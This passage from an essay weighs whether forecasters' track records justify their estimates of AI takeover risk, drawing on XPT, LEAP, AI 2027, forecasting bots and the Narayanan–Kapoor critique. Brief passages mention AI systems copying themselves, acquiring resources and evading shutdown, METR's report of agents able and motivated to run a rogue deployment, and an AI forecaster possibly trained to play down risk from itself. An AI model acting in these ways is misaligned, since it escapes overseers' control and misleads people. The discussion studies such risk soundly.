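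The same scores provide a small test of whether accuracy on other subjects carries over to AI. Besides the community's forecast, Metaculus calculates one that gives more weight to people with better records and pushes the result away from 50%. On the yes-or-no questions about AI, this version scored 0.182, clearly better than the community's 0.207. On 88 AI questions that asked for a number or a date, it did slightly worse, at 0.103 against 0.096 on a comparable scale. Weighting by track record may therefore have helped on AI questions, though not consistently, and these scores combine its effect with that of making the forecasts more extreme.

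Forecasters with strong records have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional superforecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and their predictions were far too low. The same happened in his follow-up contest for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI experts underestimated progress by even more than the superforecasters did, the reverse of the XPT result.

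People who followed AI closely did better in a survey of 421 forecasters at the start of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also close on most of the other benchmarks, but they expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. These forecasts covered only one year, so they were easier than the XPT's. Most respondents expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2040, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those who expected this kind of AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later (p = 0.39), so, as in the XPT, short-run accuracy didn't support either side of the long-run argument.

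*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that asks experts, superforecasters and the public questions about AI every month. Todd, who is on the panel, compared some of its forecasts with events up to October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies were at $100 billion by July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment.

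Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP survey from April and May of that year. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2047, three years before the median expert. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The XPT superforecasters had given 13% by 2070, but their definition was harder to meet because it included physical work, which LEAP's leaves out. Even the newer forecasts may be too slow. The median superforecaster expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.5 hours, with 80% reliability. A system reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

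Good forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence. But the 0.38% figure dates from a time when superforecasters had very different expectations about AI, so it is out of date regardless of their track records. Samotsvety's 25% estimate is just as old.

### AI 2027

Lifland also made much more detailed forecasts in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he co-wrote in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within about a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented him as a superforecaster ranked first on RAND's forecasting site, so readers could reasonably see the scenario as a test of whether that record predicts accuracy on AI.

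Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. At 75%, a year of real progress covers what takes nine months in the scenario. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%. They counted public concern about AI as their biggest error. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. Revenue grew faster than they expected. The scenario has the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

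That is impressive for a scenario that many people dismissed as absurdly fast. But the writers graded their own work, and the score depends on how they average. In the first grading, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

It's also unclear how much of the credit belongs to Lifland's tournament record. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said the timeline matched the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when they began writing. Lifland expected slower progress. His median date for AI that could take over coding was 2030 when the team's model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. His caution about the model is perhaps the best sign here that general forecasting judgment is useful on AI. But the predictions graded so far are mostly about computing power, benchmarks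 and money, and a forecaster could get all of those right and still be completely wrong about whether AI systems will try to take control.

### AI systems with good records

AI systems now have strong forecasting records. In July 2026, several were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing contest to forecast near-future events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On questions taken from prediction sites, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the organisers have to estimate how they would do now. But a separate contest in early 2026, in which people and machines answered the same 99 questions, had a similar result. Metaculus (2026) found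 that its team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 1.25 points per question, which was not a significant difference. The team's lead a year earlier was 20 points.

Anyone who believes that a track record settles whom to trust now has to decide whether to trust AI forecasting systems about the risk from AI. If one of them estimates a 2% chance of AI takeover, its record is about as good a reason to believe that estimate as a superforecaster's would be. But the estimate may depend heavily on how someone set up the system. Metaculus's instructions to its own bots, one of which won its bot tournament in early 2025, include the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible advice for predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter. On AI takeover, it could largely determine the answer, and the bot's score on car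 deliveries would not show whether the status quo deserves that much weight.

Even if an AI system had a good forecasting score, most people would want to see its reasoning before they believed its estimate of AI risk. They might also worry that its training had taught it to play down the danger from systems like itself. Anyone who asks for the reasoning doesn't think the score is enough, and can ask the same of human forecasters. Samotsvety published its AI forecasts in 2022 without its members' reasons because they didn't have time to write them up. Lifland had explained only his own reasons, in his review of MacAskill's book.

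## Can a record vouch for an estimate that can never be scored?

Readers who see Samotsvety's 25% without its reasoning can judge it only by the group's record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no record is good enough to justify basing government policy on such an estimate. They say a state that restricts AI because of a probability, for example by limiting the open release of models, should be able to explain that probability to the people who lose out, and a forecaster's past scores don't explain it. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity.

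A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by deriving it from a theory that other people accept. Scientists do both for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small ones, and physics lets them extrapolate to ones large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method works for AI, so the only reason forecasters can give for believing their estimates is that their earlier ones were good.

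### The missing reference class

Suppose someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor say this prediction shouldn't change anyone's mind, because alien landings are too unlike elections for the skill to carry over. They say the same of AI catastrophe, which is unlike anything forecasters have been scored on. It has no good reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to supply a base rate.

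Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past events can be more or less similar to the one being forecast. Greece would have been the first country to leave the eurozone, but Tetlock points out that a forecaster could have treated its exit as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI risk, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

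The alien example makes the argument look a bit stronger than it is. A landing within a year seems almost impossible, so even strong evidence of the forecaster's good judgment would leave it very unlikely. It is also a single claim, while a forecast of AI takeover has several parts, some of which are close to questions that tournaments ask. Samotsvety gave AGI a 73% chance by 2100. If takeover requires AGI, the group's 25% implies roughly a 34% chance of takeover once AGI exists. A record on AI progress is at least relevant to the 73%.

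Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the 34%, which no tournament has scored, rather than from the 73%. Raising the 73% to 95% would put the chance of takeover at 33%, and lowering it to 50% would put it at 17%. Replacing the 34% with 1.5%, the XPT superforecasters' estimate of extinction given AGI by 2070, would lower the chance of takeover to about 1%, though this substitution is rough because extinction is narrower than takeover.

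### Overestimated tail risks

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that overestimating tail risks, meaning bad outcomes with a very low probability, barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.

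F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F's logarithmic score is better. That score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts. They conclude that this kind of error is "simply empirically undetectable".

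These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Each forecaster's score depends heavily on how many surprises their own questions produced by chance, and this noise hides a tiny difference in skill. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel, because they would give identical forecasts, and get identical scores, on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%.

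The calculation for shared questions is new here and does not come from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Call G's floor e, so e = 0.01. On a question with a true probability p below e, F's expected lead in logarithmic score is

p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)).

The expected lead averaged over all questions, including the 99% where it is zero, is about e²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of the lead is also about e²/4. After N questions, F's expected lead is Ne²/4 and its standard deviation is e√N/2. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations, so N = 4 × 1.645²/e², or roughly 108,000. With the Brier score, the expected lead is about e³/3 and the variance about e⁴/3, which gives roughly 81,000. If all the questions have true probabilities below 1%, a little over 1,000 are enough with the logarithmic score.

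So the error is detectable in principle, and a thousand times easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But nobody has a record of 108,000 questions. Foretell and its successors scored 298 questions in seven seasons. Tournaments also rarely include questions about events with less than a 1% chance, because the answer is nearly always no. An ordinary tournament record is therefore almost useless for choosing between a forecaster who says 1% and one who says one in a million, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's example.

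### What this means for a 25% estimate

Samotsvety's estimate is far above one in a million. Suppose the true chance of AI takeover is 0.4%, close to the XPT superforecasters' figure for extinction, and that a forecaster habitually says 25% about events this unlikely. That forecaster would do badly in tournaments, getting a Brier score of 0.0625 each time nothing happens, while someone who said 0.4% would get almost zero. After eleven independent questions on which nothing happened, the habit would be hard to defend, because if each event really had a 25% chance, there would be only a 4% chance that none of them happened.

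An error confined to AI would be much harder to notice. A forecaster who is accurate about mergers and elections could put AI takeover at 25% when the right answer was 0.4%, or at 0.4% when it was 25%, and lose no points, because no scored question was of that kind. The tail-risk argument therefore adds little to the case against Samotsvety, which has to rest almost entirely on the objection about reference classes.

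Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should pick a number near the top of their range. But reporting the mean of the range gives the best expected score, as they note in a footnote. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, and otherwise thinks it is 20%, should report about 2.1%. That is far above 0.1%, but it is the probability their beliefs imply. In any case, Samotsvety won under the Brier score, which has no infinite penalties.

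They leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't help anyone find out how large the risk is, and their objections apply to 0.38% as much as to 25%. They also rely on track records when they write that anyone who must use the XPT's estimates should prefer the forecasters' to the AI experts', because past research found that forecasters do better. This is a version of the weak claim, and the experts have since done better than the forecasters on the XPT's own AI questions.

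### Replies and a further objection

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends putting numbers on such risks. She is a member of Samotsvety and was working at Metaculus when she wrote it. She argues that anyone who recommends an AI policy has some view of the danger, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, so she asks by how much.

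In one of her examples, a person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. The inconsistency supports her case, though, because nobody could have spotted it if the person had only called the risk negligible.

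Hickman also wants to keep track of who is repeatedly wrong about AI. If someone is constantly surprised by how fast it improves, she writes, perhaps we shouldn't trust them when they say it's all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well on further milestones, since these are no longer unique or rare events. But they worry that the milestones may not mean much. They agreed with Metaculus's 96% forecast for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

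This test makes superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk somewhat less credible, but it doesn't cover forecasts of what happens after AGI. Hickman herself says that the exact distribution of people's estimates matters less than identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe.

The Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* (2026) objects to numerical estimates of AI doom. It argues that when a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has given hundreds of other events a 17% chance, and roughly 17% of them happened. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a property of the whole set of forecasts.

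Suppose a forecaster says 17% on 200 questions, 20 of which are about new technology. None of those 20 events happens, but 34 of the other 180 do. Since 34 is 17% of 200, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, even though the technology forecasts were probably much too high. Good calibration on a mixed set of questions can therefore hide poor calibration on one kind of question, and that kind could include AI takeover.

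However, the essay goes too far in concluding that an estimate no outcome can refute tells us nothing about the world. One ceasefire can't refute a forecast of 17% either. People trust that forecast because they think the question resembles the others in the forecaster's record, so the disagreement comes back to reference classes. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true, but people can score estimates of AI takeover if 2100 arrives without one. That would be only weak evidence, favouring a forecaster who said 0.4% over one who said 25% by 0.996 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1.

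### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. The method divides forecasters with strong records into separate teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. The XPT used this kind of incentive to deal with its long horizons.

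The researchers give an example of how this can go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The low-effort answers are no longer stable if everybody knows that Anna will do the work and believes that whoever does it will arrive at the same number.

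The formal model assumes that each person's research yields the truth plus a random error. The method can't correct a bias that everyone's research shares. If all the forecasters' evidence suggests an estimate ten percentage points too high, they will report numbers that are too high by that amount, match each other and win the prize.

The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than a month ahead. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcome, another could win prizes for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the group predicting the outcome, −0.52 for the group predicting the superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a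 second measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcome.

The method worked nearly as well as ordinary scoring here, but the superforecasters on the panel were very accurate, with a median of −0.87, so trying to match them was in effect trying to match the truth. Superforecasters' accuracy about AI risk is disputed, so we can't assume the method would work as well there.

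In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams with strong forecasting records estimated how many American lives 13 pandemic policies would save. The teams hadn't communicated, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low place of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to the choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. The forecasters also expected 280,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and there were just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 in 2021, and there were nearly 317,000 in the first nine months. Good forecasters with an incentive to match each other can evidently share a large error.

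Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring may solve the problem of the long wait for outcomes, but not the lack of a reference class or the difficulty with tail risks. They add that the XPT's published medians now give future participants an obvious number to stay close to, whatever the evidence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even if the method's gains are small and limited to planning one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive.

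### Looking for earlier tests

Another approach is to find near-term events that would change people's estimates for 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts on AI risk or researchers who knew AI well, and several also had strong public forecasting records. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each summarised the other's view.

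An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table shows each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
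| Severe harm to humanity from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups hardly changed their estimates, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. A track record on short-run questions doesn't show which starting point is better for a century that may include AI far more capable than people.

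The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible tests, mostly events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. For a typical pair of participants with estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about one percentage point on average. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if the answer is no. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a yes a 1% chance.

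METR has since reported that AI agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). That isn't yet enough to answer this question yes, because it also requires the systems to evade shutdown in the wild.

Arithmetic limits how much any such test can be expected to move the sceptics. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently put the chance of it ever rising to 1% above 10%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%. The expected changes are therefore small partly because the sceptics were already so confident.

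Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the typical XPT superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. The median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, but this would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Superforecasters' records evidently persuade people who already trust superforecasters much more than people who think this problem calls for other knowledge.

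The Forecasting Research Institute expects to know by 2030 which group was better at forecasting the near-term events, but leaves open how much this should count towards trusting that group about 2100. Learning whether one of these events happened can do very little to change the disagreement about 2100. For example, the sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned participants a 10% chance, that by 2030 AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. But the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the median concerned participant put it at 20% if it happened and 24% if it didn't.
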